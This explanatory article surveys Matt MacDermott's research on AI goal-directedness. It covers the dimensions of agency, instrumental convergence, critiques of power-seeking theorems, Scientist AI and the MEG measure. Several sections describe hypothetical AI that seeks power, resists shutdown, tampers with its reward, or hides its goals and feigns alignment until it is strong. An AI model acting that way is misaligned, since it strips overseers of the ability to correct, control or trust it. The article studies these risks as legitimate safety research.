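# Matt MacDermott on Why Goal-Directedness Matters for AI Risk

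## What MacDermott means by goal-directedness and why he says it matters

In the study of artificial intelligence, goal-directedness is the property of acting as if trying to steer the world in a particular direction. A person looking for a job has it, and so does a program that plays Go to win. It matters to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because many researchers, including Matt MacDermott, trace the gravest risks from AI to systems that pursue goals. MacDermott took his doctorate in computer science at Imperial College London and worked as a research scientist at LawZero, a non-profit that develops AI without goals of its own. In January 2026 he joined the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, where he is an associate program officer for technical AI safety. He wrote most of his work on goal-directedness with co-authors, who share its claims.

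Several of those co-authors belong to the Causal Incentives Working Group, researchers who use models of cause and effect to understand agents and what motivates them. In June 2023 the group began a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. Everitt, Hammond and six others, including MacDermott, wrote the introduction. MacDermott was first author of the third post, *Agency from a causal perspective*, written with Fox and colleagues, which gives the fullest early statement of why the subject matters. While he was at Imperial, he told the Future of Life Institute that he was interested in what goals are, how agents get them and what agents do about them.

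### A thermostat and a person

A cold room has a thermostat on the wall and a woman, Ana, at a desk. The thermostat turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off above that. Ana likes the room at about 20 degrees but, unlike the thermostat, she can shut the window, put on a coat or go home.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heater on when the temperature is below 20 degrees and off otherwise, each with probability one. Ana's policy would fill a long table, with entries such as a 90% chance that she shuts the window when she is cold and it is open. A *utility function* scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. A utility function that scores 20 degrees highest and subtracts a point for every degree above or below fits both Ana and the thermostat fairly well.

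A *causal model* is a graph of variables whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others, with the probabilities attached. In this room, the temperature at nine has an arrow to the heater, and the heater, the window and the weather each have an arrow to the temperature at ten. The model can be used to work out what would happen if someone set a variable directly, for instance by jamming the heater on.

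The definition says "as if" because it doesn't require the thermostat to want anything. This wording reflects the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the view that we may ascribe goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Supposing that the thermostat "wants" 20 degrees predicts the heater perfectly, but so does describing the thermostat as a switch. Ascribing a goal is more useful with Ana. If the heater is taken away, someone who knows only that she wants to be warm can still guess that she will reach for her coat, while a record of how she used the heater doesn't help. In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) describes the general point in terms of compression. Calling something an agent means choosing a short description of it because that description predicts well in a given context. This approach appeals to AI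 researchers because they can ask whether a machine has a goal without first settling whether it has a mind.

*Agency* is a broader term than goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues say it broadly refers to the ability to act autonomously, but they equate the two for the purposes of their post. A year later, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) more carefully call the ability to pursue goals "a critical aspect" of agency. They draw on what philosophers call the standard theory, which defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, meaning action that can be explained by mental states such as goals. The later wording is better because a system might act autonomously for long stretches without pursuing any particular goal, and the argument about risk depends on the pursuit of goals.

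### From useful agents to capable adversaries

According to the 2023 post, developers have strong incentives to make AI systems more agentic, because agentic systems could do work that now needs people, such as researching a topic independently or even running a company. But a goal-directed system whose goals conflict with human interests could become a capable adversary.

The premise about incentives has held up well. In a 2025 paper, MacDermott and his co-authors describe the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents, which plan, act and pursue goals across almost all the tasks that humans can perform.

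In a written dialogue of November 2024 with the AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen (Gillen and mattmacdermott, in *Context dependent consequentialism*), MacDermott himself accepts that high capability at certain tasks requires some goal-directedness. His example is an AI that completes a six-month machine-learning project by the methods a human would use. It has to identify an objective, break it into smaller ones, plan towards them, test its ideas and revise the plan when the tests fail. He doubts, though, that this has to be the dangerous kind of goal-directedness, where a system optimises one fixed goal in every context and is very likely to seek control of resources to achieve it.

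To explain why a misaligned agent would be an "adversary" and not just a "hazard", Everitt and colleagues compare it to an asteroid. An asteroid on course for Earth intends no harm and will not resist if people try to deflect it, but an agent with the wrong goals might. It might also try to gain more influence over the world, since influence helps with many different goals (the thesis of instrumental convergence). This is why they single out goal-directedness from the other properties of a powerful technology. Most safety engineering assumes that a fault, once found, stays where it is while somebody repairs it. The comparison gives no estimate of how likely a misaligned agent is, and Everitt and colleagues themselves write "could" and "might".

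### Five uses for a better understanding

MacDermott and colleagues list five things that a better understanding of agency may let people do. They give each one line and hardly any argument, so most of the reasoning has to come from the companion posts and MacDermott's other writing.

One use is to understand the dangers and harms of powerful machine-learning systems. This follows from the asteroid comparison, since if some harms arise because a system steers, foreseeing them requires knowing what steering consists of. Another use is to evaluate whether a particular model is dangerously agentic. MacDermott had set out an ambitious form of this hope a few months earlier in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, a post he signed alone. He described a branch of research that studies the agents we come across rather than ideal ones. At its most ambitious, this research would let someone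 take a plain description of a system, such as the weights of a neural network or a cellular model of a squirrel, and identify what goals it has, if any. If that were possible in principle, he wrote, then in practice we could probably check whether an artificial agent is aligned, meaning that it has the goals we want it to have. He also hoped that such work would show whether intelligent entities are inevitably agents.

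That last question matters for design, the next item on the list. The authors want to build systems that are not agentic, such as an AI scientist or an oracle that only answers questions, or systems that are agentic in a safe way. A designer who cannot say what makes a system agentic cannot tell whether an attempt to leave out agency has worked.

The list also includes a foundation for other safety topics: interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a neural network), incentives, and generalisation (how a system behaves in new situations). Everitt and colleagues offer some support for this, pointing out that many of the field's terms presuppose agency or causation. For instance, people usually take deception and manipulation to be intentional, and intention concerns the reasons for an action.

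The remaining use is preserving human agency. MacDermott and colleagues hope to do this by learning what makes it grow or shrink, and they ask when a digital assistant or a content recommender boosts a user's agency and when it undermines it. The introduction to the series mentions existing concerns that manipulative recommendation algorithms weaken people's ability to focus on their long-term goals, and adds that society may lose some of its power to set its own course as it hands more decisions to AI. More surprisingly, the same passage suggests that helping people to help themselves may depend less on getting an AI's values exactly right than directly satisfying their preferences does. If so, an assistant that widened its users' options could do good even with an imperfect picture of what they want. The authors raise this possibility but do not develop it.

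### Why agency comes in degrees

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the components of agency with the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn. He can turn on his sprinkler or leave it off, so he has some freedom. The sprinkler affects how green the grass becomes, so his choice has influence. He waters *because* watering makes the grass green, so he would probably water less if he replaced the lawn with a variety that needs less water.

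The authors call this adaptation and consider it the most important of the three. The idea goes back to *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), on which MacDermott was the fifth of six authors. Adaptation distinguishes Ana from her thermostat quite clearly. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat's switch to a cooling unit by mistake. The thermostat will keep switching the unit on as the room gets colder. Ana, working the same switch by hand, would soon stop, because the consequences of her action shape her behaviour. The thermostat's rule stays the same until an engineer changes it.

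Timing matters to the definition. Mr Jones can adapt his watering policy to a new kind of grass if the grass changes before he settles on the policy. If it changes after he has acted, he can't respond, so his failure to do so isn't evidence that he lacks a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues divide adaptation into four aspects and add two properties, bringing the total to eight dimensions. In the table, the examples for effectiveness, robustness and retargetability are illustrations modelled on Mr Jones; the rest come from their paper.

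| Dimension | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | The range of options open to the system | A thermostat chooses only heater output; most people have many physical and verbal actions |
| Influence | How much its behaviour affects the world | A language model that only its developers use, against one with millions of users |
| Adaptation: speed | How quickly behaviour responds to a change | A person puts on a coat; a species grows warmer fur over evolutionary time |
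| Adaptation: effectiveness | How well the system performs with the change, compared with how it performs without it | The state of a gardener's lawn in a drought year and in a normal one |
| Adaptation: robustness | Which changes in the environment it can handle | A gardener who copes with drought and moles, against one who copes only with drought |
| Adaptation: retargetability | Which changes of goal it can handle | A gardener who can switch from lawns to roses |
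| Coherence | How similar the goal is from one decision to another | Governments pursue building projects for decades; the language agents of 2023, such as AutoGPT, soon veered off course |
| Self-preservation | How far the system tends to keep itself going | Humans want to preserve their own agency; a GPS navigator has no such drive |

They mention two more candidates: how well a boundary such as skin or encryption separates the system from its surroundings, and how much information the system has about those surroundings.

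On this account, agency comes in degrees because each dimension describes the strength or quality of a causal relationship. A human is more agentic than a fish, and a fish is more agentic than a thermostat. But one system can rank higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, is more coherent than humans but has far fewer degrees of freedom, so it isn't obvious whether it is more or less agentic than a person. The authors leave open whether one formula could combine all the dimensions.

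The separation has a practical side. GPS navigators and content recommenders are somewhat goal-directed and show no self-preservation at all, so the two properties can come apart. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that avoiding agents which coherently preserve themselves might keep most of the benefits of AI with a fraction of the danger. Evolution probably selected for all these traits at once in animals, they reason, but artificial systems need not face the same pressure. This is a conjecture, and the authors themselves observe that the language models of 2023 already expressed a desire for self-preservation. (Expressing a desire in text is weaker evidence than acting on it.)

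According to a footnote to the post, agency is always relative to the variables in the model. If the sprinkler broke, Mr Jones would have no agency in a model containing only the sprinkler and the grass, although he could still walk around his garden. An evaluator testing for agency could therefore judge a system harmless when it can still act on variables the model leaves out.

### The case for measuring it

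If agency is a matter of degree, a yes-or-no test will miss much of it. In their 2024 paper, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, MacDermott and colleagues propose a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It expresses how much better than chance one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.

Their reasons for wanting such a number overlap with those of the year before but are more institutional. They write that other researchers have identified agentic systems as a potential source of harm. For risks to individuals, they cite an essay by Dennett on "counterfeit people"; for systemic risks, a paper by Alan Chan and colleagues on harms from increasingly agentic algorithms and another led by Iason Gabriel; and for catastrophic risks, a paper led by Richard Ngo. They also note that Dennett and the computer scientist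 Yoshua Bengio have called for a shift towards explicitly non-agentic systems. In their conclusion, they state that many of the risks of advanced AI come from goal-directed behaviour, a premise they take from the literature and do not argue for.

MacDermott and colleagues also say their measure could help researchers and companies keep better track of how goal-directed language models and other systems are. They consider this important for governance and for dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could do serious harm). This is presumably because a test may show that a model can break into a server without showing whether it tends to pursue goals that would give it a reason to. Likewise, a regulator who wanted stricter rules for more agentic systems would need a way to identify them.

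MacDermott and colleagues raise the worry that bad actors could use their measure to create more dangerous systems by optimising them for goal-directedness. They judge that this adds little risk, since such people can already optimise a system to pursue actively harmful goals. This is fairly convincing for people who intend harm, who gain more by training an AI towards the damage they want than by making it more goal-directed in general. But it does not cover the developers discussed at the start of the 2023 post, who mean no harm and have strong incentives to make their systems more agentic. A reliable measure of goal-directedness that is easy to compute would be useful to them too.

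## Whether goal-directed AI would seek power

Everitt and colleagues rely on *instrumental convergence* when they contrast a misaligned agent with an asteroid. This is the thesis that agents with many different final goals, which they want for their own sake, will pursue the same few subgoals, such as gaining power, as a means to those goals. If the thesis holds, an AI could come into conflict with people without having a hostile goal, or any goal that concerns people.

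### Why an AI that calculates pi might want power

The standard statement comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which credits Stephen Omohundro with the underlying idea. Bostrom starts from a separate claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In one of his examples, a highly intelligent AI could care only about the decimals of pi.

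Suppose that this AI plans far better than any human. Bostrom lists five subgoals that would serve almost any agent, and each of them serves this one:

1. It will calculate more decimals if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on survival itself.
2. If someone gives it a different goal, it will stop calculating pi, so it has a reason to protect its present goal.
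3. Better reasoning would help it find faster methods, so it has a reason to make itself smarter.
4. Better technology would get more decimals out of the same energy and materials.
5. More energy and materials would mean more computers, and pi never runs out of decimals.

People matter to the AI only because they use resources it could use and might switch it off or change its goal. Bostrom concludes that in many situations such an agent would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if it could, to eliminate threats to itself. It might cooperate with people for as long as that yields the most decimals, and act against them once it no longer does.

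A modest goal doesn't guarantee that an agent will limit its use of resources. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is less useful than the last, but the agent will keep checking if using resources has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

Bostrom qualifies his argument. Without efficient technology, an agent may find that extra resources aren't worth the effort of acquiring them, and an agent that starts late may find that its rivals have already taken everything. An agent may even have reason to change its final goals, for instance to make its promises credible. Bostrom's most alarming conclusions concern a superintelligence without serious rivals, and he admits that we don't fully understand how powerful rivals would change them.

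*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a peer-reviewed paper, disputes the second subgoal. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not neglect the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. If this is right, rationality alone gives an AI no reason to resist when its developers correct its goal, though the AI in the example would still want more computers.

### The loyal friend who comes out slightly wrong

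In April 2025 MacDermott, posting on the forum LessWrong as mattmacdermott, asked whether instrumental convergence is "a thing for virtue-driven agents". He reasoned that an AI would need a quite particular goal to try to seize control of the world if the instrumental convergence thesis is false, and a quite particular goal to hold back if it is true.

MacDermott thinks some version of the power-seeking thesis is "surely true" of *pure consequentialists*, agents that want some outcome and do whatever they think will bring it about. He allows exceptions, such as an airline passenger who would rather land somewhere else but doesn't want to seize the controls because she can't fly the plane. This exception depends on her being unable to fly, so it gives little reassurance about an AI that could learn to.

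MacDermott doubts whether the thesis will apply to the AIs we get. He is "less and less convinced" that they will be close to pure consequentialists, though he leaves his reasons outside the scope of the post. His alternative is a *virtue-driven agent*, which tries to embody certain traits, not necessarily good ones, instead of bringing about certain outcomes.

MacDermott compares two training runs that go slightly wrong. In one, developers try to build an AI that maximises human flourishing but get one that maximises something subtly different, which he calls "schmuman schmourishing". That could be a disaster, because the best way to maximise the wrong thing may be to take over the world first. In the other, they try to build a loyal friend and get a "schmoyal schmend". He asks why taking over the world would be the best way to be one. Such a friend might be annoying, for instance by flattering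 too much or giving unwanted advice, but taking over the world wouldn't obviously help it do either.

MacDermott's virtue-driven agent still plans, but he pictures its outcome-seeking as an inner loop that serves an outer loop of traits. For example, the AI may have to organise a birthday party because that is what a good friend would do, and organising it requires choosing actions by their results, as a consequentialist would.

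He admits that he can't define this kind of agent precisely, that he sees no obvious mathematical definition, and that he doesn't know the philosophical literature on virtue ethics. This matters because on some definitions every policy maximises some utility function, so a virtue-driven agent would also be a consequentialist. One commenter raised a more practical problem. Consequentialism has a general method for turning intelligence into action, which is to predict the results of each option and pick the best. The commenter had looked for an equivalent method for virtue and found none. Without one, a programmer might have to write the loyal friend's behaviour situation by situation, which avoids power-seeking but is a poor way to build anything very capable.

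Another commenter objected that MacDermott had overstated the thesis, which implies only that agents will gain as much power as helps with their goals. That is a lot only when the task is very difficult. The commenter assumed an agent that doesn't pursue every last bit of success. Without that assumption, even an easy task could lead an agent to seek a lot of power, as with Bostrom's paperclip-checker. MacDermott conceded the point but added that unbounded tasks can also call for a lot of power. The commenter then argued that people will want AIs to do some very hard jobs, such as preventing other AIs from taking over, and that becoming powerful may be the easiest way to do them. MacDermott wasn't sure, because if an agent does a job in the service of a virtue, the virtue might limit which actions it considers. The commenter replied that any larger goal could do the same. This seems right,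 and it means that limits on the agent's actions protect us more than the virtue does.

The same commenter thought that the phrase "in service of" hid most of the difficulty. If we knew how to keep a consequentialist planner working for an outer loop of virtues, we could probably use the same method to keep one working for us on limited tasks, which is an unsolved problem. MacDermott answered that his picture was still very loose, and that he wasn't sure it implied that anyone could build such a task-limited AI. He has a partial defence, because training might produce what he described even if nobody knows how to produce it on purpose. But the inner planner might stop serving the outer loop whether it arose by chance in training or was built deliberately.

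A third objection was that more power allows more virtue. For example, an AI that wanted to be an equal partner to everyone could seize power to enforce equality. MacDermott said this got at the heart of the question. A powerful virtue-driven agent might work hard now so that it can embody its virtue more fully later, or it might "just kinda chill" and embody it today. Another commenter gave the example of a superintelligent child who cares only about eating candy in the next ten minutes, and so wouldn't spend that time conquering the world. MacDermott found both kinds of agent conceivable. He concluded that he might need to argue for why we should expect virtue-driven AI at all, and then see which kind the argument predicts. A real loyal friend wouldn't seize power for your sake, but this common-sense point doesn't settle the question, because the AI being discussed is one that came out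 slightly wrong.

### What the theorems prove

Other researchers have tried to put power-seeking on a mathematical footing. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would raise the chances of achieving many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

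Only the last supports the argument for catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

The best-known theorem is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In a simple example of the idea behind it, an agent can end up switched off, in room A or in room B. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways, and being switched off gets the top reward in only two of them. In the other four, the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version. Roughly, if one choice leaves an agent with all the options that another would, plus some extra ones, the first choice is optimal under at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards. They infer that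 optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, and they conjecture that such agents also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

Thorstad mainly objects that nobody assigns rewards by shuffling them. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her, and most ways of ranking those options don't put helping first, but that gives us no reason to expect a fairly decent person to harm her. He also shows how easily the result of the counting changes. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. With ten such states and two rooms, the top reward falls in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. Either a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much the same, in which case counting states predicts little, or it would happily go to Dreamland, in which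 case the threat is easy to fix.

Thorstad is equally unimpressed by an earlier model from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which divides the universe into regions. Their AI strips resources from any region it doesn't care about if it can use them elsewhere. If the value it places on a region has a limit, it strips that region too when the gain elsewhere exceeds the limit. Thorstad compares this to how he treats coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds every morning. The result is alarming only if the AI gives little weight to the region where humans live, and he says that in the model, designers could simply set that weight high.

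That is true of the model, but it's the weakest part of his case when applied to real systems, because a trained neural network has no setting for how much weight to give human welfare. Thorstad accepts that choosing the right rewards may be hard, but he insists that people argue for this instead of assuming it.

Thorstad's critique does not dispute the first of the three claims, and he says that better theorems or less formal reasoning might support the wider argument. His critique is also compatible with MacDermott's view of pure consequentialists. Thorstad refuses to rob the bank because he values things that the robbery would damage, and an agent that wanted only the money would not have that reason. The disagreement is therefore about what sort of agent training produces.

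### How training might produce the wrong goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) makes the kind of argument that Thorstad asks for. MacDermott is one of its thirteen authors. They are listed alphabetically after the lead author, Yoshua Bengio, so the order doesn't show who wrote which part.

The scenarios require only that an AI is trying to achieve its goals, not that it is malicious. Developers may specify a goal badly. For example, an AI told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases might judge that the best way is to eliminate all life. Or the AI may learn the wrong goal even when the specification is correct. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

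The most worrying case is reward tampering. A trainer can reward a bear cub with fish, but a grown grizzly may realise that it can take the fish itself. An AI that understands its own training might see that its reward is a number in a computer's memory, and that it could write the number itself. To keep receiving reward, it would have to prevent anyone from switching it off. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that, under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term expected reward is one that tampers. The result concerns an optimal policy, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that training almost always finds approximate solutions.

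Self-preservation can easily lead to humans losing control of an AI. An AI that tries to keep running has to avoid shutdown, and the surest way is to stop depending on humans and then remove their ability to interfere. While it is weaker than humans, it does better to hide its goals and act aligned. It might make a deal with people, but the deal would probably last only until the AI was strong enough to break it.

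The argument from reward describes an AI close to a pure consequentialist, with reward as its goal. About five weeks after the forum post that announced the paper, MacDermott wrote that he was losing confidence in that picture. His doubt is compatible with the paper, because Bengio and colleagues also describe a route to power-seeking that doesn't depend on pure consequentialism. Language models learn by imitating human text, and humans want to survive and gain power. A model could pick up those drives without working out that they are useful. Virtue-driven agents might therefore seek power too, since ambition is also a trait.

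### Removing the goals

If we can't reliably give an AI the right goals, another option is to give it none. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not, although further training usually makes it goal-directed. *Intelligence* covers knowledge and reasoning. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk.

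Their proposal, Scientist AI, is a non-agentic system that predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own. One part generates theories about the world, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. They restrict both its goals and its ability to act, which is limited to giving answers, in case one restriction fails. But they warn that a user could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it.

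LawZero later restated the idea in *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues that MacDermott did not sign. *The Scientist AI* keeps the three pillars but says more cautiously that removing one "substantially reduces" the associated risks, which is the better claim because all three come in degrees. It also explains how to stop goals from developing during training. For example, a system that forecasts elections and earns a reward whenever its published forecast comes true might learn to publish forecasts that sway voters. The proposed remedy is *consequence invariance*, which means that training must never give the system any feedback about what its predictions cause. The system learns only from how well it explains a fixed body of data. But a good forecaster still has to understand that forecasts can change events, so the overview proposes asking hypothetical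 questions, such as how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer. According to the overview, getting accurate answers to such questions remains an open problem.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues made the formal case in July 2026, again without MacDermott, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in the outcomes that its predictions bring about. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. To define *R*, they group randomly initialised predictors by how well they meet the training objective and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in ten thousand.

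These numbers are invented, and nobody yet has real ones. The authors expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which a random network is very unlikely to do. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. Both expectations are plausible, but the theorem takes *R* and *C* as inputs. The design is also unfinished. One step must separate facts from people's claims, and the authors specify what it must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

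They also address the objection that accurate prediction is itself a goal, and might lead a system to seek power in order to make the world more predictable. They answer that nothing in training favours a predictor for making its predictions come true. They rule out subtler feedback too, such as choosing between versions of the system by how well each did after release.

The authors say that their argument covers a predictor that develops hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, attacks through malicious prompts, or several predictors that interact. The argument also does not establish that the predictor's data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers, so an honest system could fail to foresee a disaster. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

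The biggest omission is the safety of agents that developers build on top of the predictor. LawZero says it is working on such extensions now. Many developers will probably want to use the predictor in an agent. It could still help by estimating the harm from each proposed action and blocking the risky ones, but the system around it would have goals again.

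## Why he wants a formal definition, and the one he proposes

MacDermott's virtue-driven agent is worth discussing only if it differs from an agent that maximises a utility function. One commenter on his 2025 post, *is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven agents*, argued that it doesn't, because "anything that outputs decisions implies a utility function". But if every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, then "this AI has a goal" is true of every AI, virtue-driven or not, and is therefore uninformative.

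### A utility function for everything

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* describes a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A". Neither seems to have a goal, but a theorist can model both as maximising expected utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* shows how to do this with a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does in each situation. A twitching creature then maximises it perfectly. But this utility function only restates the policy, so it doesn't help anyone who doesn't already know how the creature behaves.

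MacDermott replied to the commenter that the claim is true only "in a boring sense". His counterexample was a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system moves from state to state by choosing actions. He said that some policies in such a process maximise no utility function over states except one that gives all states the same score.

A mouse, the usual example in this literature, shows the difference. There is cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, goes left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. Suppose it always goes left. A utility function that rewards going left fits this mouse perfectly, but only restates what it does. No preference about the cheese fits, because a mouse that wanted the cheese would go right half the time, and so would a mouse that wanted to avoid it.

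The commenter answered that the boring sense was enough to show that a virtue-driven agent would benefit from more intelligence, which had been their original point. MacDermott asked which mathematical result or procedure they had in mind. Another participant had already given a good reason to doubt that the boring sense is enough. An agent might want ice cream but take some money instead, because it isn't clever enough to see that one of its other options leads to ice cream. Anyone who infers a utility function from its choices will conclude that it prefers the money. If the agent becomes smarter, it will take the ice cream and score lower on that utility function.

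MacDermott and colleagues had built a remedy into their measure the year before. The analyst chooses *target variables*, the parts of the world the system might be trying to influence, and leaves out the system's own actions. The mouse that always goes left then no longer counts as pursuing a goal. This works only if the target variables don't themselves record the actions. If an analyst tracked the position of Shah's robot from moment to moment, some utility function over those positions would still make the twitching look like a goal. MacDermott and colleagues also mention another possible remedy, penalising complicated utility functions.

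### Earlier attempts

Kenton and colleagues, including MacDermott, had tried to define agents by whether they adapt. *Discovering Agents*, a forum post about that work, gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as any agent could, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues turned the idea of adaptation into a procedure that takes a causal model and identifies which variables, if any, are an agent's decisions.

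In an appendix to the 2024 paper, MacDermott and his new co-authors criticise that procedure. It relies on "mechanism variables", which set the probabilities of ordinary variables, such as how likely the cheese is to be on the left. But nothing settles which variables count as mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent in a model of the mouse that includes them but not in essentially the same model without them. The modeller also has to include variables that represent the agent's utility, whereas MEG adds the utility function as a hypothesis and tests it. The procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer, which fits poorly with the view that agency comes in degrees. It is also theoretical, while MEG is straightforward to program.

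They concede that the older approach has one advantage, which is that it covers what a system would do if things changed, while MEG is based only on the situations that actually come up. If someone treated the rock's size as its "choice", the rock would get a high MEG score as long as the pipe stayed the same.

In 2023 MacDermott and a co-author had also tried to measure optimisation. Their paper, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, contains perhaps the clearest statement of what he hopes to get from formal work. Information was a vague idea until Claude Shannon found a way to measure it in bits, on the same scale in every context, and MacDermott hopes somebody can do the same for optimisation.

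They began with a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which counts how many of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. Achieving the second best of eight outcomes puts you in the top quarter, which is worth two bits, the same as predicting two coin tosses. This measure ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Achieving the second best of three outcomes should score higher when it is almost as good as the best.

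Utility functions contain that information, but they have no natural scale or zero point. Doubling every score, or adding five to each, leaves the preferences unchanged. MacDermott and his co-author tried measuring each outcome from the worst one, but this failed because anyone could add an impossible catastrophe and make the measure as small as they liked. The fault in a method based on John Wentworth's work was that doubling the scores doubled the number of bits.

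A follow-up post that August explained why this was so hard. It listed six formal requirements. A measure of optimisation should:

- change continuously;
- ignore the scale of the utility function;
- ignore its zero point;
- be zero when expected utility stays the same;
- rise whenever expected utility rises;
- average in the ordinary way when someone chooses between actions at random.

The authors proved that the only measures that meet all six rules are versions of expected utility, with a particular choice of scale and zero point. They took this as moderately strong evidence that an interesting measure would have to break one of the rules. One such measure, suggested by Scott Garrabrant, breaks the averaging rule. It measures how little you could have disturbed the default course of events and still got a result at least as good. The authors didn't choose a measure, and said they had no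 plans to continue the work.

### How MEG scores a mouse

MEG asks a different question. It measures how well a goal predicts what a system does, so a system doesn't earn a high score merely because things turn out well. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function to test.
2. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, find the policy that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. ("Maximum entropy" means as random as possible.) This policy represents the hypothesis that the system pursues the goal with a certain degree of competence and isn't trying to do anything else.
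3. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats every available action as equally likely.

In symbols:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *m* is one of the policies from the second step, and "max" means we use the best of them. *m*(*d* | *s*) is the probability that *m* assigns to action *d* in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of available actions. Σ adds up the results over all the system's decisions, and E averages over the situations and actions that arise when the system follows its own policy.

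In a Markov decision process, the policies from the second step differ only in the rationality parameter, *β*. For a single choice, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility). When *β* is zero, the choice is random, and as *β* grows, the best action becomes almost certain. A negative *β* favours the worst action.

Suppose our mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, and its utility is +1 with the cheese and −1 without. The best prediction also assigns the cheese a probability of 80%, which requires *β* = log 2, or about 0.69 (all logarithms here are natural). The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. If we predicted the choices by coin toss, the average would be log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

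| How often the mouse gets the cheese | Best *β* | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Never | Minus infinity | 0.69 |

A mouse that succeeds four times in five scores just over a quarter of the maximum, so MEG is not a success rate. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 with respect to the cheese, but it would score 0.69 if the analyst made its direction of movement the target, which would bring back the triviality problem.

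When the analyst doesn't know the system's goal, MEG is the highest score among all utility functions over the target variables. With a target as simple as "cheese or no cheese", there are effectively only three to check: wanting cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring.

### What follows from the definition

MEG avoids the scale problem that made the earlier attempts fail. It adapts a method for inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. If we used that method with *β* fixed at 1, a mouse that always got the cheese would have an average log probability of −0.13 when the utilities were +1 and −1, but −0.018 when they were +2 and −2, even though the preference is the same. MEG adjusts *β* to fit the behaviour, so doubling the utilities halves the best *β* and doesn't change the score.

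The score can't fall below zero, and for each decision it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of available actions, so ten decisions with two options each allow a maximum of about 6.9. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many choices the system had. A system that makes thousands of decisions could outscore the perfect mouse while pursuing its goal sloppily.

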